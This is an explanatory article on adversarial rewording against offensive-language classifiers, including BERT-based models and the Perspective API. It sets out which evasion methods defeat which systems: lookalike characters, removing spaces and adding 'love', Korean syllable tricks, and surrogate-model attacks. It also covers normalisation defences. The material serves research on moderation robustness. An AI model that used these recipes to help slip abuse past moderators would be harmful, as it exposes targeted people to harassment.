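# How offensive language classifiers withstand adversarial rewording, and what their architecture contributes

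## Offensive language classifiers and what counts as an attack on them

An offensive language classifier is a program that labels a text, usually a short one such as a comment or post, as offensive or not offensive. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and compare it with a fixed threshold. Websites use the result to delete a comment or set it aside for a human moderator. People who want to post abuse can reword it so that the classifier misses it but readers still understand it. Researchers treat this adversarial rewording as an attack on the classifier, and test classifiers by carrying it out themselves.

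What counts as offensive depends on the labelling rules. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) had annotators mark a tweet as offensive if it contained profanity or an open or veiled insult or threat aimed at someone, so a tweet that swears about the writer's own bad day counts. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built its Perspective API to detect "toxicity", which it defines as comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they are likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower than either, since it targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. A classifier reproduces the rule behind its training labels, so failing to flag a post can be an error under one rule and correct under another.

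Perspective is the best-documented case of such a classifier in use. It is a free web service, launched in 2017, that scores text sent by other programs. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it peaked at 500 million requests a day, and they list the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Of the 223 papers whose use of Perspective they classified, 83 tested it as a detector, 50 used it to measure online discourse, 29 used it to filter the training text of language models, and 61 used it to grade text written by such models. Text that such a classifier misses can therefore end up outside comment sections, for example in a language model's training data.

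The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue that automated moderation itself will continue, and recall how quickly many platforms adopted it in the first weeks of the pandemic. Some operators have moved to general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one respondent recommends a triage feature based on such a model because each community can adapt it to its own rules.

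### One comment through the pipeline

An offensive language classifier might receive the comment "@Tom You're a clueless muppet #SitDown", followed by an eye-rolling emoji. NULI is a convenient example of such a classifier. It came first among 104 teams in the main task of OffensEval, a public competition described in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019). NULI builds on BERT, a Google language model that learned general patterns of English from a large body of text before being trained on insults.

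Text cleaning comes first. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) reports that NULI turned emojis into English phrases and split hashtags into words. Its version of BERT ignores capitals, and the competition's organisers had already replaced user names with a placeholder. The result is roughly "@user you're a clueless muppet sit down face with rolling eyes". The runner-up in the competition, vradivchev, also deleted stop words (very common words such as "you" and "a"), so its classifier received less of the sentence. About a third of the teams did some cleaning. A few shortened stretched words ("Hiiiii" to "Hi") or restored disguised ones ("c001" to "cool"), so normalisation against disguised spelling was already in use in 2019.

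The tokeniser then splits the cleaned text into units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "muppet" may be split into "mup" and "pet". The tokeniser adds a special token at the start and passes on a list of numbers, one for each unit. The later stages receive only these numbers, not the letters, so typing "mupp3t" changes their input even though readers would still recognise the word easily.

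The encoder turns each number into a vector. *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) describes the base version of BERT as having 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and as representing each token by 768 numbers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the others, so the pieces of "muppet" get different values after "you're a clueless" than in a remark about a puppet show.

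The encoder outputs one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to the single vector the classifier needs for the whole comment. BERT-type classifiers usually keep only the final-layer vector of [CLS], a special token placed at the front, and drop the rest. This assumes that the [CLS] vector has gathered the gist of the comment by taking in information from the other tokens across twelve layers. Other designs average the vectors of all tokens.

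A linear layer turns the pooled vector h into one number. It multiplies each of the 768 values by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w · h + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z is 1.4 for the muppet comment. The score is then 0.80, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. If a rewording lowers z to −0.3, the score falls to 0.43 and the comment passes. The score only has to fall below the threshold, so a drop from 0.52 to 0.49 evades the classifier just as a drop to 0.01 would.

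The 0.80 does not mean "80% offensive". Hartmann and colleagues point out that a Perspective score matches neither the severity of a comment nor the share of annotators who would object to it, and that researchers picked their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. An operator cannot simply lower the threshold until nothing gets through, because a lower threshold catches more disguised insults but also raises more false alarms. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that fewer than 3% of randomly chosen tweets are offensive. Even at 3%, a classifier that catches 61% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise about 18 correct alarms and 48 false ones per 1,000 tweets.

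### The main designs

The simplest detector is a word list, which flags a text if it contains at least one listed word. It needs no training and outputs only a yes or a no, not a score. Its decisions are easy to understand, but anyone who guesses which words are listed can evade detection by avoiding them.

A convolutional network (CNN) represents each word as a vector and slides small filters along the sentence. Each filter responds to a pattern spanning a few neighbouring words, such as "you" followed closely by an insult, and the network bases its score on these responses. Perspective's production model was a CNN when Rusert and colleagues tested it. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) note in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that a newer version uses Charformer, an architecture with no fixed vocabulary of tokens.

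Recurrent networks process a sentence word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. In an LSTM (long short-term memory), learned gates control what the memory keeps and drops, which helps the network connect distant words. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a variant with fewer parameters. Researchers often run one copy of the network forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then combine the two into a BiLSTM or BiGRU. The BiLSTM of Zampieri and colleagues passed word vectors through the recurrent layer and an average pooling layer, then used a further layer to turn the result into a probability for each label.

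BERT-type transformers relate every word directly to every other, as described above, instead of carrying a memory from word to word. They are also pre-trained, so a few thousand labelled tweets are enough to adapt them. Seven of the ten best teams in OffensEval's main task used BERT. The best entry without it, MIDAS, combined the votes of a CNN and two recurrent networks.

A prompted large language model needs no labelled comments. The operator writes an instruction that explains what counts as offensive and adds the comment to be classified, and the model generates a verdict. The operator can change the rule in a minute by editing the instruction, whereas the older designs would need new labels and new training. Dan and colleagues find that such models generalise well to new kinds of text, but that their confidence is poorly calibrated and their verdicts are inconsistent where norms differ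 between regions.

Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025 and found that 55.4% used transformers or large language models (summarised in Vergani, 2026, *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*). Older designs still matter for the study of attacks, partly because much of the evidence comes from them.

### What makes a rewording an attack

Write s(x) for the score of a text x and τ for the threshold. The attacker starts from an offensive text that the classifier catches, so s(x) ≥ τ, and looks for a second text x′ such that

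1. s(x′) < τ, and
2. readers take x′ to mean what x means.

Anyone with access to the classifier can check the first condition, but there is no formula for the second. Rusert and colleagues asked reviewers to rate how easily they could read the altered tweet, and then to judge whether it conveyed the meaning of the original fully, partly or not at all. The second condition is important because a rewording can lower the score simply by removing the insult. If the writer swaps "muppet" for "person" and deletes "clueless", the classifier is right to let the comment through.

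Every classifier misses some offensive texts and flags some harmless ones even when nobody is trying to fool it, and these ordinary errors don't count as attacks. Hartmann and colleagues collect examples from Perspective, which labelled replies that argue against hate as hateful and missed hate that only background knowledge reveals. A test set can estimate the average rate of such errors over the texts people happen to write. An attacker, however, searches for texts that get through. If each variant of an insult had a 10% chance of slipping past, independently of the others, a writer with 20 variants would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. Real variants are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a classifier with a low error rate can still be easy to beat.

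Much of this field's vocabulary comes from research on images, but the rule that an attack must leave its target looking the same transfers badly to text. The rule is natural for pictures because they consist of thousands of brightness values, and an attacker can change the label by shifting all of them by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Letters can't be changed in such small steps, so a reader can usually see the alteration. Some attacks get around this by swapping Latin letters for Cyrillic ones of nearly the same shape. *Don't be a Fool* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2024) mentions this line of work but focuses instead on alterations that users really make in Korean comment sections, such as stray symbols in the middle of a word. These work because readers don't mind them, even though they are easy to see. For offensive text, the sensible requirement is that people still understand the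 message, and perhaps that they can read it without much effort.

### What the attacker has to work with

How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can find out about the classifier. At one extreme, they have all its weights, as with any model whose owner has published it. They can then compute which tokens raise the score and which replacements would lower it fastest, before trying any of them.

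More often the attacker can only send texts and read the scores. But they can still find the word that raises a comment's score most by deleting one word at a time and noting how far the score falls. Jigsaw gave access to Perspective's scores to everyone whose application it accepted, so in principle a would-be abuser could test comments on the same model that a newspaper used.

The search is slower when the classifier gives only yes/no answers. A user whose comment is removed can't tell whether an altered version has lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.55, because that version is removed too. Rusert and colleagues' attack needed a graded score, so they did not use the word list, which returned only 0 or 1, to guide it.

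The attacker may also have no access to the target. They can then prepare the text against a surrogate classifier that they can query, and hope it also evades the target. Rusert and colleagues built their study around this case, on the assumption that a platform does not let outsiders experiment with its detector. When the surrogate and the target were the same classifier, the share of offensive tweets it caught fell close to zero. But when they used one version of their word-replacement attack to prepare tweets against MIDAS and then showed them to NULI, the share NULI caught fell only from 61% to 44%.

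Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows even less. This attacker never queries the classifier and rewrites a chosen share of the words in ways common in Korean comment sections. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to what an annoyed person does, though a determined group that shares what works would soon know more.

### Counting the damage

Out of 100 offensive texts, the NULI classifier catches 61 before alteration and 44 after it. This is a drop of 17 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms (17/61). Both measures are correct, but Rusert and colleagues report percentage points while Yu and colleagues report relative percentages, so a "17" from one paper is not directly comparable with a "20.6%" from the other.

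A classifier's recall is the share of offensive texts it catches, which here fell from 0.61 to 0.44. Rusert and colleagues call this accuracy, which elsewhere means the share of all texts, offensive or harmless, that a classifier labels correctly.

Attack success rate is measured text by text, as the share of texts caught before alteration that the classifier misses afterwards. If all 44 texts caught at the end were among the original 61, the rate is 17/61, again 28%. But alteration sometimes makes the classifier catch a text it had missed before. If the classifier lost 20 of its 61 and gained 3 new ones, it would still catch 44, but the attack success rate would be 20/61, or 33%. In the tests of Rusert and colleagues, one crude alteration raised the share of texts NULI caught by six points.

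Recall ignores false alarms; a program that flags everything has perfect recall. Precision covers the other side, as the share of flagged texts that really are offensive. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the offensive and harmless classes, so the smaller class counts as much as the larger. OffensEval's organisers chose it because their classes were so uneven. If the example also included 200 harmless texts, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of them both before and after the attack, F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.57 for the offensive class and from 0.89 to 0.85 for the harmless class. Macro F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.71, a drop of 9 points, compared with 17 points for recall.

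A classifier can also have a respectable macro F1 but be poor at detecting offensive language, as the first results on the competition's data show. The support vector machine in the first row is an older kind of classifier that works from the individual words in a tweet.

| Model (Zampieri and colleagues) | Recall on offensive tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.43 | 0.69 |
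| BiLSTM | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Flag nothing | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The BiLSTM scores 0.75 but misses more than half of the offensive tweets, and a program that flags nothing still scores 0.42. NULI won the competition with 0.829. When Rusert and colleagues rebuilt it, it caught 61% of offensive tweets, the figure used above, while their word list caught 54%. The rebuilt NULI therefore misses about four in ten offensive tweets before any attack, and an attack success rate leaves those out.

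### The test sets

Four collections of labelled text supply most of the numbers on how these classifiers hold up.

OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset of Zampieri and colleagues, contains 14,100 English tweets. The test set has 860 of them, 240 offensive and 620 not. The tweets were collected by searching for keywords that tend to attract abuse, so the dataset has many open insults and few subtle ones. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) still reports its final results on the same 860 tweets, where each offensive tweet accounts for 0.4 percentage points of recall on the offensive class.

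SOLID, by Rosenthal and colleagues, extends OLID with nine million tweets collected using very common words such as "the" and "of". Four models trained on OLID jointly labelled the training tweets, without human annotators. The test set is much larger than OLID's, with 3,002 offensive tweets and 2,991 others.

The KoLD dataset (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2022) contains 40,429 Korean comments on NAVER news articles and YouTube videos, 20,130 of them offensive. Annotators saw the title of the article or video next to each comment, which matters because people writing in Korean often leave out whom they are talking about.

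K-HATERS, also Korean, is the largest of the human-labelled sets, with 192,158 news comments. In *K-HATERS*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate offensiveness from 0 to 2 for each possible target and derived four classes from the ratings: normal, offensive, and two levels of hate. Only 27.1% of the comments were classed as normal, so a test on this set includes a far larger share of abuse than an ordinary stream of posts would.

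## Changing characters, and undoing the change before classification

The simplest way to disguise an insult is to keep the words and change their spelling. A writer can swap two letters, split a word with a space or symbol, or replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Adding a friendly word at the end is just as easy, and early studies of evasion, from 2018 and 2019, mostly tested alterations like these. The obvious remedy is normalisation, which restores the usual spelling before the text reaches the classifier. It works much better against some alterations than others, and each step also damages some text that nobody meant to disguise.

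### From a changed letter to a lost signal

During training, a classifier learns which tokens tend to come with the label "offensive". This helps later only if the same tokens appear again, so it does not help with an altered spelling such as "mupp3t".

Older classifiers keep a list of whole words and replace everything else with a single token, usually written [UNK] for "unknown". "Mupp3t", a rare surname and a mistyped "tomorrow" then all become the same token with the same vector. The classifier receives "you're a clueless [UNK]", and the score depends partly on which label [UNK] tended to go with in training. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that had learned, from a small collection of tweets about refugees and Muslims, to associate unknown words with harmless text. It labelled 89% of merely rude tweets as not hateful, which made it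 seem unusually good at telling them from hateful ones, but on average more than 40% of the words in those rude tweets were outside its vocabulary. Misspelling an insult can therefore make such a network more likely to label a comment harmless.

BERT-type classifiers rarely need [UNK], because they can split an unfamiliar word into pieces. The tokeniser takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the remainder. "Mupp3t" might become "mu", "pp", "3" and "t". These pieces preserve the spelling, but their vectors reflect the other words in which they occur. The encoder could learn that this sequence means "muppet" if it appeared often enough in the training data, which is unlikely for a newly invented spelling. If the vocabulary lacks any of the word's characters, the tokeniser replaces the whole word with [UNK].

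Some models build a word's vector from overlapping fragments of its letters, but this helps less against changed characters than one might expect. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, point out that swapping two letters changes different fragments in every word. The vector therefore moves in a different direction each time, and the classifier may have no general pattern to learn.

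Both groups chose misspellings that people can read. Gröndahl and colleagues swapped two letters near the middle of a word, leaving the first and last in place because psychologists had found that the outer letters matter most to readers. Kurita and colleagues shuffled inner letters, swapped in look-alike characters or substituted a similar string from a dictionary. They altered only words likely to matter. To find these without querying any target, they fitted a simple linear classifier to a public set of 1.8 million labelled comments and took the 50,000 words most strongly linked to toxicity.

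These changes reduced BERT's recall from 0.91 to 0.61 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.31 on the OLID tweets. To check that the meaning survived, Kurita and colleagues had ten people rate the toxicity of 200 comments, each in its original form and in a version with both altered words and added harmless ones. They found no statistically significant difference between the versions in the 800 ratings, but with only two ratings per version, the test could easily have missed a modest loss of meaning.

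### Korean syllables: INSERT, COPY and DECOMPOSE

Korean offers more ways to alter a word because its letters are grouped into syllable blocks, each with an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. Yu and colleagues looked through existing collections of offensive comments and sorted the alterations they found into three families. INSERT adds something meaningless, such as a space, a symbol or a run of the letter ㅋ, the Korean equivalent of "lol". COPY repeats a sound in a neighbouring syllable, so that the word looks wrong but sounds nearly right when read aloud. DECOMPOSE splits a block into separate letters.

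The table shows how a Korean BERT model's tokeniser splits the insulting phrase 쓰레기 같은 (literally "like trash"). The mark ## means a piece continues the word before it.

| Alteration (Yu and colleagues) | Altered text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 쓰레기 같은 | 쓰레기, 같, ##은 |
| INSERT, laughter letters | 씈ㅋㅋㅋ레기 같은 | [UNK], 같, ##은 |
| INSERT, space | 쓰 레기 같은 | 쓰, 레, ##기, 같, ##은 |
| INSERT, symbol | 쓰@레기 같은 | 쓰, @, 레, ##기, 같, ##은 |
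| COPY, initial sound | 쓸레기 같은 | 쓸, ##레기, 같, ##은 |
| COPY, middle sound | 쓰레에기 같은 | 쓰, ##레, ##에, ##기, 같, ##은 |
| COPY, final sound | 쓰레기 가튼 | 쓰레기, 가, ##튼 |
| DECOMPOSE, final sound | 쓰레기 가ㅌ은 | 쓰레기, 가, ##ㅌ, ##은 |
| DECOMPOSE, whole syllable | ㅆㅡ레기 같은 | [UNK], 같, ##은 |

In the original phrase, the word for trash is a single token. When laughter letters are added, the first ㅋ joins 쓰 to form the unusual syllable 씈. The tokeniser cannot cover the resulting word with known pieces, so it replaces the word with [UNK]. Splitting 쓰 into its two letters has the same result. Inserting a space or an @ keeps the syllables intact but separates them, and each syllable also occurs in many harmless words.

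The two alterations of a final sound change only "like" and leave the word for trash intact. This happens often in these tests because Yu and colleagues choose the words to alter at random, while a person trying to evade detection would alter the insult. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) point out in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* that earlier studies often altered either every word, which probably overstates the effect, or single words regardless of their content, which probably understates it.

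With 60% of the words altered, this Korean model's macro F1 falls from 78.6 to 70.7 under INSERT, 70.3 under COPY and 65.7 under DECOMPOSE. Yu and colleagues conclude that alterations that exploit Korean spelling are harder to handle than added symbols. Their results support this for DECOMPOSE but hardly for COPY, where the score is only 0.4 points lower than under INSERT.

### Spaces and friendly words

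Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers and altered the hateful texts in the test sets in six ways. The table gives F1 on the hateful class for three of the seven. The first model uses fragments of one to five characters, and the other two use whole words. The third feeds the output of a CNN into a GRU.

| Alteration (Gröndahl and colleagues) | Character fragments, Wikipedia | LSTM, Twitter | CNN with GRU, Twitter |
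|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Two letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Space inside each word | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Words typical of harmless texts added | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Adding a space inside a word turns one known word into two unknown ones. Removing every space does far more damage, because the whole comment becomes one unknown word. Every altered comment then reaches the network as the same single token, so they all get the same verdict, which here was "not hateful". The fragment model is less affected because most fragments of a word like "muppet" stay the same when a letter changes or a space is removed.

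Gröndahl and colleagues also tested adding between 10 and 50 random words after each hateful text. Unlike changing characters, this leaves all the original tokens intact, but they make up a smaller part of what the classifier combines into one score. It reduces the fragment model's performance more than any change of spelling or spacing does.

Gröndahl and colleagues' best-known attack removes all spaces and adds the word "love". Removing the spaces leaves word-based classifiers with an unknown token, which might push them towards either label, and "love" tips them towards harmless. F1 fell to 0.01 or lower for all five word-based classifiers, and from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55 for the two that use character fragments. The attack also worked on Perspective, lowering the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 0.88 to 0.35. Published attacks on a live service date quickly, and Perspective had already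 improved against older ones. A misspelt version of the same sentence, which Hosseini and colleagues had reported at 0.17 in 2017, scored 0.82 when Gröndahl and colleagues tried it again.

In 2022, Rusert and colleagues repeated the spacing and "love" attacks on the classifiers from the OffensEval competition. Their spacing attack is more extreme, adding a space after every character. The table shows the percentage of offensive OLID tweets that each classifier still caught, calculated from the reported drops.

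| Alteration (Rusert and colleagues) | NULI | vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 69 | 66 | 68 | 54 |
| Space after every character | 67 | 61 | 15 | 66 | 54 |
| All spaces removed | 67 | 61 | 0 | 34 | 54 |
| "love" added | 61 | 55 | 58 | 67 | 54 |
| Spaces removed and "love" added | 61 | 55 | 2 | 30 | 54 |

By 2022, the attack that had severely weakened every word-based model had no effect on NULI, while MIDAS lost 64 points. Rusert and colleagues attribute the difference to word segmentation, a cleaning step that restores word boundaries. NULI, vradivchev and the word list had such a step, and MIDAS did not. The results are better evidence about the effect of text cleaning than about how BERT compares with older networks, since a plain word list kept its original performance as well as NULI did.

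NULI's six-point gain under the spacing attacks may not be an improvement, because the test used only offensive tweets and so didn't measure whether the garbled spacing also made NULI flag more harmless ones.

### Look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, contains almost 150,000 characters, many of which look alike. The Latin "a" (number 97) and the Cyrillic "а" (number 1072) look the same to a reader, but a tokeniser treats them as unrelated characters.

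VIPER, a program from Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, goes through a text one character at a time and, with probability p, replaces the character with a similar one. Eger and colleagues drew up three lists of similar characters. They built the first by comparing images of the characters, each drawn on a 24-by-24-pixel grid. The second uses official Unicode names, so "à" can replace "a" because its name is "Latin small letter a with grave". The third and mildest gives each letter a single substitute, the same letter with an accent.

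Six annotators tried to restore the original sentences. Even with 80% of the characters eligible for replacement, they got at least 93% of all characters right on average. They found the accented version almost as easy as clean text and the version based on Unicode names noticeably harder. The language-processing systems' performance fell by almost the same amount under both, so how hard a change makes text for people to read does not reliably predict how much it reduces a model's performance.

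Eger and colleagues measured the damage on toxic comments with AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. AUC fell by 30% only when p reached 0.9. Because guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, a 30% drop takes a classifier that starts near 1 about 60% of the way to guessing. The effect also depends heavily on which characters change. When VIPER happened to alter the slur in one comment, the classifier's total score over six categories of toxicity fell from 3.29 to 0.11. When it altered only the word "he" in another, the total rose from 3.26 to 3.39.

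Rusert and colleagues also ran VIPER on the OLID tweets. Their five classifiers lost an average of about 20 points of recall at p = 0.1 and a little over 50 at p = 0.4. NULI, which missing spaces had barely affected, fell from detecting 61% of offensive tweets to 6%.

People use this trick outside the laboratory. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) took 41 offensive English words, replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic look-alike, and searched Twitter for the results. They found 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts, the oldest from 2009. Although they searched only for Cyrillic substitutes, the tweets contained 1,281 different non-Latin characters, excluding emojis, and each tweet had about 17 such characters. Disguising one insult takes far fewer, so many of these writers must have altered whole stretches of text. They most often replaced the vowels a, e and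 o.

The disguise also confused Twitter's language detection. In a sample of 700 of these tweets, human annotators judged 92% to be in English, while Twitter had tagged 21% as English and 61% as Czech, a language that doesn't use Cyrillic letters. A platform that picks its classifier by language could therefore send a disguised English insult to the wrong classifier.

### Mapping characters back

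Character mapping, which replaces unusual characters with ordinary letters, is a good first step in normalisation. Rusert and colleagues used each character's Unicode name to find its replacement. Where VIPER had inserted "ȃ", named "Latin small letter a with inverted breve", their program took the letter that follows the word "letter" in the name and restored a plain "a".

They ran VIPER in four settings, combining two lists of characters with two values of p. The attack lowered the five classifiers' recall by an average of 37 points without mapping and 7 points with it. But their mapping program had an advantage, because it used the same Unicode names that VIPER had used to choose many of its substitutes. A look-alike's name often doesn't match its appearance. The Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "p", for example, is named "er" after its sound, so a program that relies on names would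 not turn it into a "p". For such letters an operator needs a table of characters that look alike. Cooper and colleagues surveyed widely used Python libraries and found none that covered all such characters, so they wrote a script for the Cyrillic letters and replaced the rest by hand.

VIPER does not account for all of the remaining 7 points either. With the accent list, each classifier lost the same amount at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.4. If some accents had survived the mapping, four times as many should have caused a larger loss. The mapping therefore seems to have removed them all, so the remaining loss must come from the cleaning step itself, perhaps because it also changed other symbols in the tweets. This step raised NULI's recall by 7 points and lowered MIDAS's by 18.

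Cooper and colleagues tested mapping on their 700 real tweets with seven publicly available transformer classifiers. F1 for hate speech ranged from 0.04 to 0.52 before mapping, from 0.52 to 0.67 after they replaced the Cyrillic look-alikes, and from 0.59 to 0.71 after they replaced all look-alikes. With mapping, the weakest classifier caught 48% of the hateful tweets, up from 2%.

Another classifier in the same test had a higher F1 score after mapping but was less accurate. Its recall rose from 0.46 to 0.98, while its precision stayed at 0.46 and its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.53. Nearly all of these tweets contain swearing, but only 40% are hate speech. Mapping made the disguised swear words readable again, but it can't help a classifier tell swearing from hate speech, and this one then flagged almost every tweet.

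Mapping does the most damage to text in other languages. A table that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters turns a Russian comment into a jumble of two alphabets, and stripping accents changes the spelling of French words and Turkish names. Eger and colleagues tried replacing each unusual character with the ordinary one closest in shape. This slightly lowered performance on clean English text, which they attributed to the foreign words in it. An operator can limit the harm by mapping only words that mix alphabets, though this misses any word made entirely of look-alikes.

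Numbers and symbols need separate rules. Gröndahl and colleagues note that a program could easily turn numbers back into letters, since their substitutions followed a fixed scheme. Real writers are less consistent, and a "1" may stand for "i", "l" or the number one. Stretched words are easier to restore. Kurita and colleagues removed characters repeated more than three times in a row, which repairs "stupiiiiddddd" but leaves "iidiot" unchanged.

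In Korean, the alteration that hurt the classifier most is also one of the easiest to reverse by rule. Unicode arranges the 11,172 possible syllables in a regular grid, so a program can calculate the number of a syllable from the positions of its letters:

syllable = 44032 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final

For ㅆ (initial number 10) and ㅡ (vowel number 18) with no final consonant, this gives 50416, the number of 쓰. The same kind of rule can move a stray final consonant back into the block before it. But it would also move letters used for laughter, turning 가ㅋㅋ ("go, lol") into 갘ㅋ, which contains the kind of syllable that INSERT creates to break the tokeniser. COPY is harder to catch because it mostly produces ordinary syllables with no stray letters. Yu and colleagues tested changes to the classifier's pooling, but did not measure what such rules would achieve.

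### Finding the words again

Once the letters are in order, segmentation restores the boundaries between words. A typical program deletes all spaces, considers different ways of cutting the text, and chooses the cut whose words are most common in ordinary writing:

score of a cut = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word n)

If "you" is one word in a hundred and "muppet" is one in ten million, splitting "youmuppet" into "you muppet" scores −2 − 7 = −9, using base-10 logarithms. The split "youm uppet" consists of two strings that do not appear in the program's data. If the program assigns each a probability of one in a trillion, that split scores −24, so the program picks "you muppet". It handles "m u p p e t" the same way because it deletes spaces first.

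When Rusert and colleagues added segmentation to MIDAS, the loss from removing spaces and adding "love" shrank from 64 points to 33. The classifier still caught only half of what it had caught before the attack. Adding "love" alone had caused a loss of just 8 points, so most of the remaining loss must have another cause, and splitting words in the wrong places is a likely one. Segmentation makes mistakes on text its word counts don't cover. It could split an unfamiliar surname such as Hancock into two words, one of them rude, and it can't reliably handle foreign phrases or new slang.

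For classifiers that work with character fragments, a simpler option is to remove all spaces. Gröndahl and colleagues did this in both the training and the test texts, so that an attacker had no spaces left to tamper with. F1 fell by at most 3 points.

Spelling correction comes next because it requires correct word boundaries. For each word outside its dictionary, a spelling checker finds dictionary words one or two edits away (an edit adds, deletes or replaces a letter) and usually picks the most common. With an off-the-shelf checker, Gröndahl and colleagues raised the LSTM's score from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70. The small network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims recovered only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 before the attack. Its vocabulary was so small that it probably lacked many of the corrected words too.

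A spelling corrector that prefers common words can miss insults, which are often less common than similarly spelled words. It may change "gti" to "get" when the writer meant "git". Shuffled letters can also be ambiguous even in principle. Kurita and colleagues mention "there" and "three", which differ only in the order of their middle letters. Some disguises contain no spelling mistake. "Duck" can stand in for a swear word, but a checker that examines one word at a time won't correct it because it is spelled correctly.

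The checker also "corrects" words that were not misspelled. With a dictionary of standard English, it may turn the Scots "hoose" into "goose", and it treats unfamiliar names and community slang the same way. Someone who writes "d*mn" may be softening the word out of politeness, and restoring it makes the comment more offensive than the writer intended. To limit such damage, an operator can score both the raw and the restored text and use the higher score. A bad correction then can't hide an insult that the classifier would have caught in the raw text, but a false alarm on either version is enough to flag the comment.

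The steps also interfere with each other. Suppose someone removes the spaces and swaps two letters, so that the comment ends in "cluelessmupept". Because "mupept" isn't a word, the segmenter may split it into "mu", "pep" and "t". The spelling checker then processes these pieces separately and doesn't recover the insult. The two steps could probably have reversed either alteration alone.

### Restoring a text from its context

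People read "duck" correctly in "the duck is swimming" because of the surrounding words, and Kurita and colleagues built a model that also uses this context. They altered 70% of the words in a large collection of web text and comments, blanked out 10%, and trained a small transformer to predict the original words from the damaged ones and their neighbours. A toxicity classifier then took the transformer's vectors as input. For the training, they had to know the types of alteration in advance, but not which words an attacker would pick.

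The new model withstood altered characters only slightly better than BERT. Its recall on Wikipedia comments fell by 28%, to 0.64, while BERT's fell by 33%, to 0.61. When Kurita and colleagues left the spelling alone and repeated harmless phrases from the comment at its end, the new model did worse than BERT, with recall of 0.81 against 0.88. Averaging the two models' scores raised recall under the combined attack from about 0.60 to 0.73, but F1 stayed at about 0.59, so false alarms also increased.

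Large language models are trained on far more text, including a great deal of bad spelling, and an operator can ask one to rewrite a comment in plain form. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, who collected the disguised tweets, have since tried this. In *The Lies Characters Tell* (2025), they conclude that normalisation with large language models can effectively unmask offensive content behind look-alike characters. Such models suit this task because no fixed table covers all the substitutes that people find.

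*RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with newer models, although it concerns spam, not insults. It uses 600 invented messages of the kind that lure people to gambling, fraud or pornography sites, each disguised in six ways. The disguises imitate those on Chinese platforms and include words that sound alike, characters split into their parts, strings of emoji codes and altered web addresses. Ten models had to return the plain message, its purpose and the web address. The table shows six of the models. The character error rate is the number of edits needed to correct the model's version, divided by the length of the correct text.

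| Model (Liu and colleagues) | Character error rate | Address correct | Message, purpose and address all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 94.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 95.2% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 73.4% | 45.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.2% | 35.2% | 16.1% |

The best models correctly restore almost every character in text that combines several disguises and would defeat a chain of simple rules. An operator who chose a weaker model to save money would get a much poorer restoration. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 make about the same number of character errors, but Kimi K3 gets the address wrong more than twice as often, so the position of the errors matters as much as their number. The same would hold for an insult, where one wrong letter in the key word can prevent detection even though ten wrong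 letters elsewhere may have no effect.

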